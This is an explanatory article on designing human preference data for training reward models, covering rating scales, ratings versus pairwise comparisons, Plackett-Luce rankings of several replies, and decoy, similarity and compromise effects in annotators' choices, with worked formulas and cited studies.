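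Longer scales look less stable when measured by exact repetition of answers, but more stable when measured by correlation. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, people rated treatment goals twice, and 12% of ratings changed on a three-point scale, 25% on a five-point scale and 32% on a nine-point scale. Moving from 7 to 8 counts as a changed answer but hardly lowers a correlation. When the researchers collapsed the nine-point answers into broader categories, only 9% changed. Rates of changed answers on scales of different lengths are therefore comparable only after the categories have been merged.

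Five to seven degrees seem a sensible default for a developer. However, none of these experiments used chatbot replies, and people may have fewer distinctions to report when judging a long answer to an unfamiliar question than when rating a restaurant they remember.

### Rating replies or comparing them

Ratings and comparisons of the same items can produce different winners. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single replies from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Separately, they collected choices between pairs of the same replies, with "equal" allowed. When they treated the higher-rated reply in each pair as the winner, the ratings disagreed with the choices on 58% of 500 human-judged pairs.

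That figure overstates the conflict. A pair with equal ratings counts as a disagreement if the annotator later chose A, and equal ratings are likely when about 80% of replies score above 4 and people give many 7s. The format was also not the only thing that varied. When different people compared the same pair, they agreed only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one of them answered "equal".

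Bansal and colleagues also found that the way people evaluated the final replies affected whether training on ratings or on choices looked better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several replies. When people compared the picked replies with a reference answer, the model trained on choices improved on the base chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the replies instead, the improvements were 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

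In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, and gave each group 50 paintings. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including composition and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per genre on the same aspects, answering "A wins", "tie" or "B wins". The experts' rankings agreed more when built from the comparisons than from the ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

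However, each expert's comparison ranking used about 24 judgments per painting, while the rating ranking used one. A fairer test converts the ratings into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs. The experts still agreed more when comparing, but by a smaller margin, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs when comparing, and their converted ratings matched on 28.7%. The experts always did the comparisons after the ratings, so familiarity with the paintings may explain some of the difference.

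Allowing ties brought back some variation between experts. One expert never declared a tie, while another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

Comparisons also took much longer, at about 108 hours against 7 for the ratings. A ranking from one expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours of work, correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's ranking. A ranking from three experts' ratings, which took under an hour and a half, correlated at 0.910. Each correlation is with the full panel's ranking in the same format, so the two are only roughly comparable, but they make it doubtful that comparisons are a more efficient use of experts' time in this setting.

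The gap in favour of comparisons was much larger among lawyers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended quality levels, asking for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and nuance. On each task, a lawyer either scored all three answers against an expert checklist or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers supplied 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons. The answer with the higher intended quality won 66.9% of comparisons, but when answers were paired by their checklist scores, it scored higher in only 54.2% of pairs. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median checklist took 4.73 minutes.

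Pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task widens the gap between comparisons and checklists. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklists. Each type of pair had about 17 judgments per task, so if lawyers favored the intended order two to one, their pooled judgments would match it nearly every time.

Two features of the design limit how far this result applies to ratings in general. First, the study used checklists of legal points rather than a single score from 1 to 7, and on about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality scored the same. The checklists may have missed what the prompts varied. Second, the better answers were also longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length, had lawyers judge 300 new pairs, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of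 the comparisons' advantage over chance. Removing that share would leave a win rate of roughly 56%, close to the checklists' 54%. This adjustment is probably too large, because a thorough legal answer often needs to be longer and length may have helped the checklist scores too.

Whether people give ratings or comparisons may matter little for training a reward model. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, trained one model on ratings of how well captions matched images and another on an equal number of comparisons. The models' rankings correlated with average human ratings at 0.812 and 0.804, respectively. In an experiment with eight people, participants were again faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating.

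### Why one person's 4 is another's 2

A simple model explains much of the advantage of comparisons. Suppose a person who finds an item's quality to be q gives it a rating of c + s·q, where c is how generous the person is and s, which is positive, is how widely they spread their ratings. Subtracting the same person's ratings of two items gives s(qA − qB), which removes the effect of generosity but not of spread. A graded comparison also depends on spread, because someone who likes strong language will say "much better" where another person says "slightly better". A forced choice records only the sign of the difference, which removes both effects but also loses all information about the strength of the preference.

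Raters can differ widely in these habits. Even with reference works for the score levels open beside them, the painting experts gave average marks ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme marks, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each genre had its own panel. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that personal scale use can account for up to 25% of the variation in questionnaire scores. It also warns that these habits can inflate reliability, since a person who always avoids the top mark will avoid it again on a retest. One study it reviews found more variation from personal scale use on a six-point scale than on a four-point one, so longer scales may leave more room for these habits.

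The usual correction subtracts each annotator's average rating and divides by their standard deviation. If everyone judged the same items, this removes differences in c and s. If they judged different items, it can turn the justified low marks of an annotator who received mostly poor replies into average ones. The correction also erases sincere disagreement about overall quality, since a person who thinks nearly all the replies are bad becomes indistinguishable from one who thinks they are fine but marks strictly. No rescaling can recover a distinction that the annotator never reported, so two replies that both got a 7 stay tied.

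Zhao and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons instead. For each genre and aspect, they picked three to six paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, used these to fix the scale, and used the comparisons to order the rest. Scores from two fitting methods then differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without the fixed paintings. Some of this reduction is a result of the design, because both methods pull scores towards the same fixed points.

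### Inferring strength from behaviour

If stated strength depends on personal habits, developers might infer strength from other signals instead. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, and groups agree more when one item is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals. Because the same response time may not indicate the same strength of preference for everyone, it compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their order.

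Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. Let d₁ and d₂ be the model's score gaps for these two pairs, each measured from the chosen reply to the rejected one. The method ranks the faster choice first, the slower one second, and an imaginary item with a fixed value of zero last. It then applies the Plackett-Luce model to this ranking:

P = exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1) × exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1)

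The second factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of the slower choice. The first is largest when the faster choice has the bigger gap. If the gap is 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one, the product is 0.42. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.17, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix in data without response times.

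In simulations with known scores, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% of the data. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the information in the times. These times were also simulated, using models in which stronger preferences produce faster answers. The language-model experiments used agreement between annotators as the signal instead. Real annotators also answer quickly when the replies are short, or when they are tired and click the left-hand reply without reading either one. Comparing each annotator's response times only with their own does not remove this problem, because their fastest answers may be the ones they thought about least, and the reward model would learn those as their strongest preferences.

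## Choosing among or ranking three or more items

Developers can get more information from a single pair by asking how much better one reply is than the other. They can also show annotators more than two replies and have them pick the best or rank them all. The annotator reads the prompt only once, regardless of the number of replies. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI had its annotators rank replies to collect comparisons faster.

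### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to K items. The probability that somebody picks reply A as the best is its share of the total strength, where strength again means the exponential of the score:

P(A is best of K) = exp(rA) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K))

For a full ranking, the model supposes that the annotator picks the best reply, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and carries on until one is left. Writing r₍ₖ₎ for the score of the reply in kth place, the probability of the ranking is the product of these choices:

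P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(r₍ₖ₎) / (exp(r₍ₖ₎) + exp(r₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + exp(r₍K₎))

Suppose four replies A, B, C and D have strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so their scores are 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The ranking A, B, C, D then takes three choices:

1. A wins against all four: 4 / (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.40.
2. B wins against the remaining three: 3 / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.50.
3. C wins against D: 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67.

The product is 0.133, which makes this the most likely of the 24 possible orders and 14 times as likely as its reverse. If an annotator gives this ranking, the gradient raises the scores of A and B, with magnitudes 0.6 and 0.2, and lowers those of C and D, with magnitudes 0.2 and 0.6. B's score rises because the increase from being chosen second is larger than the decrease from not being chosen first.

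With two replies, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The same model holds for any pair within a longer ranking, so A finishes above B in 4/7 of rankings regardless of C and D. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Real choices can violate it when an added reply closely resembles A or is plainly worse than A.

### What six pairs from one ranking are worth

A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Even without the second result, learning that A beat B raises the chance that A beat C from 1/2 to 2/3 when all orders are equally likely. Six independent forced choices could come out in 64 ways, which is 6 bits of information, but only 24 of these patterns form a consistent order, so the ranking carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits.

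Developers care more about how precisely the answers determine the scores. When the replies are equally good, Plackett-Luce implies that picking the best of m replies gives as much information about their scores as 2(m − 1)/m separate forced choices between random pairs of them. A ranking is a series of such picks among the remaining replies, so the information from each pick can be added together.

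| Query | Replies to read | Maximum bits | Worth in separate forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Rank four | 4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Rank nine | 9 | 18.5 | 12.3 |

Picking the best of four replies seems inefficient compared with a forced choice between two, because the annotator reads twice as many replies but provides only one and a half times as much information. Ranking all four provides more than twice as much information as picking the best, if people order the lower places as carefully as they would choose between two replies.

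The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are thus worth about 12 independent ones, which helps explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when the team shuffled the pairs together. Each of the nine replies takes part in eight pairs, so a single pass over the data could update the model eight times on the same reply. To process a prompt's pairs together, the team averaged the loss over all of them and updated the model once:

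loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The model then had to score each reply only once, which saved computation, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine replies counts no more than a ranking of four, although it carries about three times as much information.

The alternative is to fit the Plackett-Luce formula to the whole ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared this with splitting the ranking into pairs, for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. If people rank as Plackett-Luce assumes, both methods converge on the true rewards, but fitting the whole ranking gives less variable estimates in large samples. Fitting the whole ranking also had the smaller error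 in simulations with up to 500 rankings, and its advantage was greater with nine items than with four. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gives the intuitive reason that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

The loss from splitting is modest, though. For equally good replies, the variance formulas in Zhu and colleagues give a loss of about 6% of the information for rankings of four and 12% for rankings of nine. Splitting also has an advantage when annotators don't work from the top down. With the same four strengths, an annotator who repeatedly eliminates the worst remaining reply would produce the ranking A, B, C, D with probability 0.127 instead of 0.133. The whole-ranking formula is then slightly wrong, but the Bradley-Terry formula for each pair still holds.

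### Which replies share the screen

Offering more replies helps only if they differ in ways that people care about. For example, if a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If a religious annotator sees four replies and all are secular, their choice shows only which one they mind least.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this is a common problem. When they sampled four replies independently from a language model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a single model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then trained language models towards particular values. Models trained with independently sampled replies beat the originals about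 as often as chance, while those trained with the deliberately varied replies won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the replies on offer but doesn't show how well the method works with human choices.

Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to build Community Alignment, in which 3,603 annotators from five countries made 233,319 choices, each among four replies. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the replies came from the prompt for varied replies and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Such a dataset covers more of what people might want, but it doesn't record how annotators would rank the three replies they didn't choose.

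*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) kept more of this information by having people score every reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The dataset also labels the highest-scoring reply as chosen, picking at random if there is a tie. A developer who trains only on these labels loses the ties and the order of the remaining replies, although the scores contain both.

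Collecting more comparisons does not make up for missing kinds of reply. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions in which a system that picks the action with the highest learned score falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. The data include too few comparisons of some actions, so the system can overestimate the score of one of them and pick it. Their remedy is to lower the scores of actions with little data.

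Even with a good pool of replies, researchers must choose which ones to have people rank together, and 100 replies can form 3.9 million sets of four. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) choose the sets whose rankings would give the most precise estimates of the Plackett-Luce scores. They use random sampling to avoid checking every set.

### Scoring one to four translations at a time

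The theory so far assumes that people judge four items as well as they judge two. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of items affects judgments. Professional translators judged Japanese translations of 38 English documents drawn from news, social media posts and narrated videos. Each document had ten translations, one by a person and nine by machines. The translators saw one, two, three or four translations of the same document at a time. They marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, in steps of five.

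Each translator saw a given document in only one of these formats. Two of the document's translations appeared twice, so the researchers could measure how far a person's two scores for the same translation differed. The table gives the average difference in points between scores for the same translation, both within and between annotators, with 99% intervals.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between annotators | Difference within annotators | Errors marked per segment |
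|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 ± 1.1 | 9.7 ± 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 ± 1.0 | 14.1 ± 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 ± 1.1 | 10.5 ± 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one and produced the best agreement between annotators. Showing three also gave the most stable ranking of the ten translation systems when the researchers used only part of the data, though the rank correlation was only slightly higher than with one per screen (0.813 against 0.802).

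The differences within annotators do not support this choice. They were smallest with four translations, and the intervals for one, three and four all overlap. Consistency was clearly worse with two translations than with one, and nothing about the task explains why two would be harder than both one and four. When the researchers asked how many translations they could handle at once, the translators answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. If there were only six translators, one person's habits could account for the worse result with two translations.

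The speed results also offer little reason to prefer exactly three translations. Most of the time saving came from going from one translation to two, and the pattern varied with the material. For social media posts, people took 55.4 seconds per segment with one translation, 39.2 with two, 55.7 with three and 42.7 with four. Some of the overall saving may also reflect less thorough work. With three translations on screen, people marked about a fifth fewer errors per segment than with one, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%.

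The better agreement between annotators could be partly due to people using a narrower range of the scale, which brings their scores closer together even if their opinions are no closer. The gap between the average scores of the best and worst systems shrank from 22.4 points with one translation per screen to 18.7 with three. This 17% reduction is about the same as the 15% reduction in the difference between annotators. Using a narrower range doesn't affect the rank correlation, so it is better evidence for showing three translations than the difference in points.

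A separate, smaller experiment suggests that instructions can matter as much as the number of items. Zouhar and colleagues kept one translation per screen but added clearer guidelines, a tutorial and descriptions of what each range of scores means. The difference between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, nearly as much as it fell in the main experiment when each screen showed three translations instead of one.

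The researchers also checked whether a translation's score depended on its position on the screen or on the other translations shown with it. Position made very little difference. When the same translation appeared beside more similar rather than less similar neighbours, its score changed by between +0.4 and −1.1 points, depending on the number of translations and the measure of similarity. The largest drop occurred with four translations on the screen. Better neighbours lowered the score in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

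These effects are small, and they should largely cancel out in a system's average because the researchers assigned neighbours at random. They matter more for a reward model, which learns from individual replies. If a reply appears on only one screen, nothing offsets the effect of an unusually strong neighbour.

### Judging items together or alone

The design of the translation experiment draws on a distinction between joint and separate evaluation that the psychologist Christopher Hsee examined in 1996. Features that are hard to judge without a comparison matter more when people evaluate items side by side than when they evaluate each one alone, so the two formats can produce opposite preferences.

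Suppose one reply about unemployment benefit lists six deadlines and contains two typos, and another lists three deadlines in flawless prose. Someone who sees only the first reply notices the typos but can't tell whether six deadlines is a lot. They might rate that reply 4 out of 7, while someone who sees only the second might rate it 5. An annotator who sees both notices that the second reply leaves out half the deadlines and picks the first. This could explain some of the conflict Bansal and colleagues found between ratings of single replies and choices between two replies.

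The translation scores may be an example. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when translators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three or four, perhaps because its advantages were easier to notice next to machine translations. But only one point separated third from fifth in the one-at-a-time ranking, so the change could be due to chance.

A clearer result is that all ten systems scored higher when their translations appeared alongside others. The average score was 72.9 for translations shown alone, 79.7 in pairs, 76.9 in threes and 76.8 in fours. A developer who pooled scores from screens showing different numbers of items would train a reward model to prefer replies that raters had seen alongside others.

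The right format depends on the quality being judged. Most chatbot users see one reply at a time, so rating replies separately is closer to their experience. But a user who never learns about the missing deadlines may be satisfied with a reply that harms them. Side-by-side comparison therefore suits qualities that matter whether or not the user notices them, such as completeness. For tone, side-by-side comparison may give weight to differences that no user would see.

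### When people rank only the top and bottom with care

Ranking many items takes effort, and people can compare only a limited number at once. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to offer no more than seven options, but some InstructGPT annotators had to rank nine replies. Annotators may easily identify the best and worst replies but order the middle ones arbitrarily.

Suppose everyone ranks A first and D last, and 80% prefer B to C. If half the annotators order the middle two at random, B beats C in only 65% of rankings, and the gap that a reward model learns between them falls from 1.39 to 0.62. With nine replies, a person who places the top two and bottom two carefully but orders the other five at random produces 26 careful pairs and 10 random ones. The random pairs are mostly close calls, where the reward model most needs good data.

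If developers know which positions in a ranking are reliable, they can leave out the rest. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) uses a version of Plackett-Luce in which each person ranks only their top few items and can decide how many. The formula multiplies the probabilities of those choices only. In the earlier example, the probability of A first and B second is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, whatever the order of C and D. If annotators name only the best and the worst, say A and D, the developer adds the probabilities of the two rankings that fit, 0.133 for A, B, C, D and 0.100 for A, C, B, D.

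Ranking only the top three of nine equally good replies is worth 5.2 forced choices, compared with 12.3 for a careful full ranking. Ranking only the top replies also gives the reward model little information about how bad the worst ones are, which matters if the developer wants the language model to avoid them.

A small study allows a rough check of whether annotators take less care with lower ranks. Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024), in *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, had three freelance annotators each rank three explanations, without ties, at 104 points in conversations about 11 science and technology topics. The human expert's explanation came first in 18% of rankings, GPT-4's in 49%, and that of GPT-4 following an outline in 33%.

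The annotators seem to have chosen the second-best explanation with as much care as the best. When plain GPT-4 won, the outlined version came second about 71% of the time, compared with the 65% that Plackett-Luce predicts from the first-place shares. When the outlined version won, plain GPT-4 came second about 73% of the time, exactly as predicted. If the annotators had stopped paying attention after choosing a winner, the other two explanations would have shared second place about equally. But choosing second place among three items means comparing only the remaining two, so the result may not hold for choosing fifth place among nine.

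The three annotators still disagreed often. Their overall rank correlation was 0.167, equivalent to agreeing on about 58% of pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to personal preferences, but nobody ranked the same explanations twice, so it could also reflect inconsistency in each annotator's own rankings.

Partial rankings raise a further problem if people leave out some comparisons more often than others. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, studied this with wine purchases, where popular wines appear in far more comparisons than obscure ones. They estimate how likely each comparison is to enter the data and weight it by the inverse of that probability, so a comparison with a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times. The weighting works when known features of the items, such as price or region, explain which comparisons are missing. It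 would not correct for annotators skipping replies that are too close to call, because the omission then depends on the preference itself. Letting annotators rank replies equally would record those close calls as ties.

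## How an added item changes the choice between the first two

Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to a grieving user, one secular (A) and one religious (B), and split evenly. A developer then adds a third reply. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the third reply can take votes from both A and B, but the annotators who still choose A or B must still split evenly between them.

This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For any two sets S and T that both contain A and B, it requires that

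P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from T) / P(B from T)

as Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, define it. Plackett-Luce satisfies the rule because the two probabilities in each ratio have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves exp(rA)/exp(rB). The rule is what allows a developer to give each reply a single score, to pool votes from screens of two, four and nine replies, and to reuse the same scores for second place once the winner of a ranking is out of the way.

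The rule also restricts choices between two options. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, note that the rule implies weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that if most choices favour A over B and B over C, most must favour A over C. The circular 60/40 preferences described earlier therefore break the rule, even though no annotator sees three replies at once.

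### A near-copy of one reply

If the third reply, A′, repeats A in slightly different words, Plackett-Luce gives all three replies the same score and predicts a third of the votes for each. But the 50 people who wanted a secular reply still want one, and they can now choose either A or A′. If they divide evenly, A and A′ get 25 votes each and B keeps its 50.

A model fitted to these votes gives B twice the strength of A, although voters split evenly between A and B alone. B's score is therefore higher by ln 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the standard objective then multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by 1,024. Adding an equal number of votes on the original pair only halves the gap in scores, to 0.35. The model then predicts that B gets 59% of votes against A alone and 41% among the three, but the true share is 50% in both cases.

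The error also depends on what annotators report and how the developer processes it. If they rank all three replies, half of them put both secular replies on top and half put both at the bottom. Splitting these rankings into pairs gives the correct gap of zero. Fitting the whole-ranking formula puts A ahead by 0.25, because whenever one secular reply wins, the other places second, ahead of B, and the formula includes this as additional evidence. If annotators name only a winner, splitting no longer gives the correct gap. B beats A in 50 pairs and loses to it in 25, so the gap is ln 2 again.

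Tomlinson and Benson point out that pooled data from a mixture of groups can violate independence even if every person obeys it, so nobody in this example has to be irrational. Half the annotators strongly prefer secular replies and half strongly prefer religious ones.

This situation is likely when replies are sampled from one language model, because most of them take that model's usual approach. In the Community Alignment experiments, only 15% of sets of four such replies included a traditional one. If every reply had the same small chance of being traditional, about 94% of the sets with a traditional reply would contain exactly one, alongside three similar replies. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer the traditional reply and the rest divide evenly among the other three. The traditional reply wins with 30% of the votes against 23% for each rival, and the fitted model scores it 0.25 higher.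 If annotators had chosen between it and only one rival, it would have lost 70/30, and the model would have scored it 0.85 lower.

### Similar items share votes

In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects to explain this pattern. A person picks a feature, with more important features more likely to be picked, and rules out every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left. In the example, half the annotators start by looking for a secular reply, which rules out B, and then choose between the two copies almost at random. Exploring Economics' *The Quirks of Human Decisions* gives the same case with two near-identical albums by one musician, which each get a quarter of the choices, and an album by another.

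Tversky tested independence with a simple visual task, judging numbers of dots, and with two tasks that involved trade-offs, choosing between gambles and between college applicants. Independence held reasonably well for the dots. For the gambles and applicants, an added option drew disproportionately many choices away from the option it resembled, a pattern called the similarity effect.

A near-copy takes more of the original's share the more people prefer it to the original. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up soft drink market in which Coke and 7-Up split the choices evenly when they are the only options. Nearly everyone who wants a cola prefers Pepsi, so adding Pepsi leaves Coke with 1%, Pepsi with 49% and 7-Up with 50%. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to these shares would score Coke 3.9 below 7-Up. A reward model could score a reply just as low if it is only slightly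 worse than its near-copy but reliably loses to it.

### A worse item can help the one it resembles

Adding a clearly worse copy of one option can have the opposite effect. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40, which was worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second.

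Adding a decoy raised the share of the option it resembled by 9.2 percentage points on average, though only about 2% of choices went to decoys. This attraction effect violates a weaker rule than independence. The rule, called regularity, says that adding an item can't make an existing item more popular. The similarity effect violates independence but not regularity, because the added item only takes choices away from existing items.

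The table applies these results to a pair that people originally chose equally often. Under Plackett-Luce, the gap would stay at zero in every row.

| Third item | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for the third item | Fitted gap rA − rB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good copy of A | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.69 |
| Slightly better copy of A | 1% | 50% | 49% | −3.91 |
| Clearly worse copy of A | 59% | 41% | 0% | 0.36 |

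The last row uses the average gain across different groups of students. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The favoured option got 56% of choices with a decoy and 53% without. In 69 cases a student chose it only when the decoy was present, and in 40 cases only when the decoy was absent, so much of the switching was probably ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues also suspect that some students repeated their earlier answers.

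It is less clear why decoys work. A beer rated 40 may stretch the range of quality, making the 20-point gap between the original beers look less important. Decoys of this kind had the largest effect, at 13 points, but stretching the range further with a beer rated 30 did not increase the effect. Alternatively, people may assume that every option on the list has buyers, and take the decoy as a sign that others like that sort of product. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this second explanation with beers, cars and television sets. They also linked the size of the effect to how much people knew about the product and how involved they were in the task, both of which vary among annotators.

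### The pull of the middle

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option that is easiest to justify, for example because it beats another on the list. In his study of 372 students, a cheap beer had a 31% share when the only alternative was a better, more expensive one. Its share rose to 43% with a decoy that made it look better and fell to 19% with a decoy that favoured its competitor. Among students warned that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, the difference in share between the two decoys was 17 points larger on average. Annotators who expect a reviewer to check their work are in a similar position.

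People can also justify choosing an option because it is a compromise. Simonson offered calculators on which more functions came with a higher chance of needing repair. The model with 16 functions and a 3% repair risk had a 26% share when it was the most basic of three and 48% when it was in the middle. Across five kinds of product, options gained an average of 17.5 points by becoming the middle one, and the gain was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases. An apartment 6 miles away gained 16 points when the list included a closer, shabbier apartment, even though the closer one was marked as unavailable. The warning about evaluation made almost no difference to the compromise effect in this study, which counts against explaining both effects by the need to justify choices to others.

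The theory paper *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) gives another reason to treat decoy and compromise effects separately. It describes a rule that credits each option for its rank on every attribute. Suppose a decoy beer costs $2.20 and has a rating of 40. The $1.80 beer is now two places ahead of its competitor on price but still only one place behind on quality, so it gains. The same rule can't produce a compromise effect, because an option that comes second on both attributes never earns more credit than both extremes, which each come first on one attribute and third on the other. A correction for decoys may therefore not correct for compromises.

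### Decoys without numbers

Researchers disagree about whether decoys work when options aren't described only by numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or read about at least one feature instead of getting a number for it. None showed an attraction effect. In one, people sampled cherry and grape drinks, and the share choosing the normal grape drink fell from 53% to 39% when a watered-down grape drink was added, though the drop could be due to chance.

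They then varied only the description of the options. In a choice between a safe and a risky gamble, a decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 21% to 37% when numbers gave the chance of winning, but only from 34% to 35% when a shaded wheel showed the same chance. For television sets, the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% with numerical quality ratings, but the share fell from 53% to 35% with sample pictures. A much larger online repeat confirmed the effect with numbers but not the fall with pictures.

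An earlier study had found the effect with descriptions that combined verbal explanations and numerical ratings. Frederick and colleagues reproduced it with the same materials, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ratings and kept the words. This is their most relevant result for chatbot replies.

Yang and Lynn (2014) also often failed to find the effect when options weren't described in numbers. In a reply published the same year, Huber, Payne and Puto maintained that the effect is reliable under the conditions of the original test and listed factors that weaken it. Their 1982 paper had predicted a weaker effect for more complex options, because people would find it harder to notice that one option is worse than another in every respect. Simonson cites two studies that found the effect when people played their chosen gambles for real money, so it isn't confined to hypothetical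 choices. Gambles are easy to describe in numbers, however. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) examines the difference between quantitative and qualitative attributes, which may matter more than whether people see pictures or digits.

### From shopping to chatbot replies

None of these experiments asked people to judge chatbot replies, so the size of the effects in preference data is unknown. The similarity effect is the most likely to carry over, because it requires only similar replies and annotators with different tastes, and both are common.

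The attraction effect is doubtful for long replies, because they have no numerical ratings and one is rarely obviously worse than another in every way. Exceptions might include a truncated copy of another reply, and tasks where annotators score each reply before choosing, since the scores give them numbers to compare. When Frederick and colleagues had people rate the television pictures first, a decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%, but having people rate gambles first produced no effect.

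Compromise effects are plausible for qualities with an obvious middle, such as length or caution. An annotator who sees a short, a medium and a long reply may pick the medium one as the safe choice. The reward model would then learn a preference for a length that depended on the other two replies.

The experiment in which translations scored slightly lower beside better ones tested a related effect, but it measured scores instead of choices. A direct test would show everyone the same two replies and add a third for a random half. It would need about 450 choices in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 59%, the size of the average decoy effect.

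### Scores that depend on the set

Instead of avoiding these effects, a developer can model them. DeepHalo builds on a formula that breaks down an item's score into its own value and the influence of the items around it:

score of A in the set = v(A) + Σ v(A; k) + Σ v(A; k, l) + …

The first sum runs over every other item k, the second over every pair of other items, and so on. The term v(A; k) is positive when k is a decoy for A and negative when k is an equally good near-copy of A. A compromise effect requires a positive v(A; k, l), because A is in the middle only when both extremes, k and l, are present.

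*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) shows how the first sum alone can reverse a choice. In its example, item a has a value of 0.1 and gains 0.6 from the presence of b and 0.4 from c, for a total of 1.1, while b totals 0.8. Replacing c with d lowers a to 0.7 and raises b to 0.9, so b now scores higher than a.

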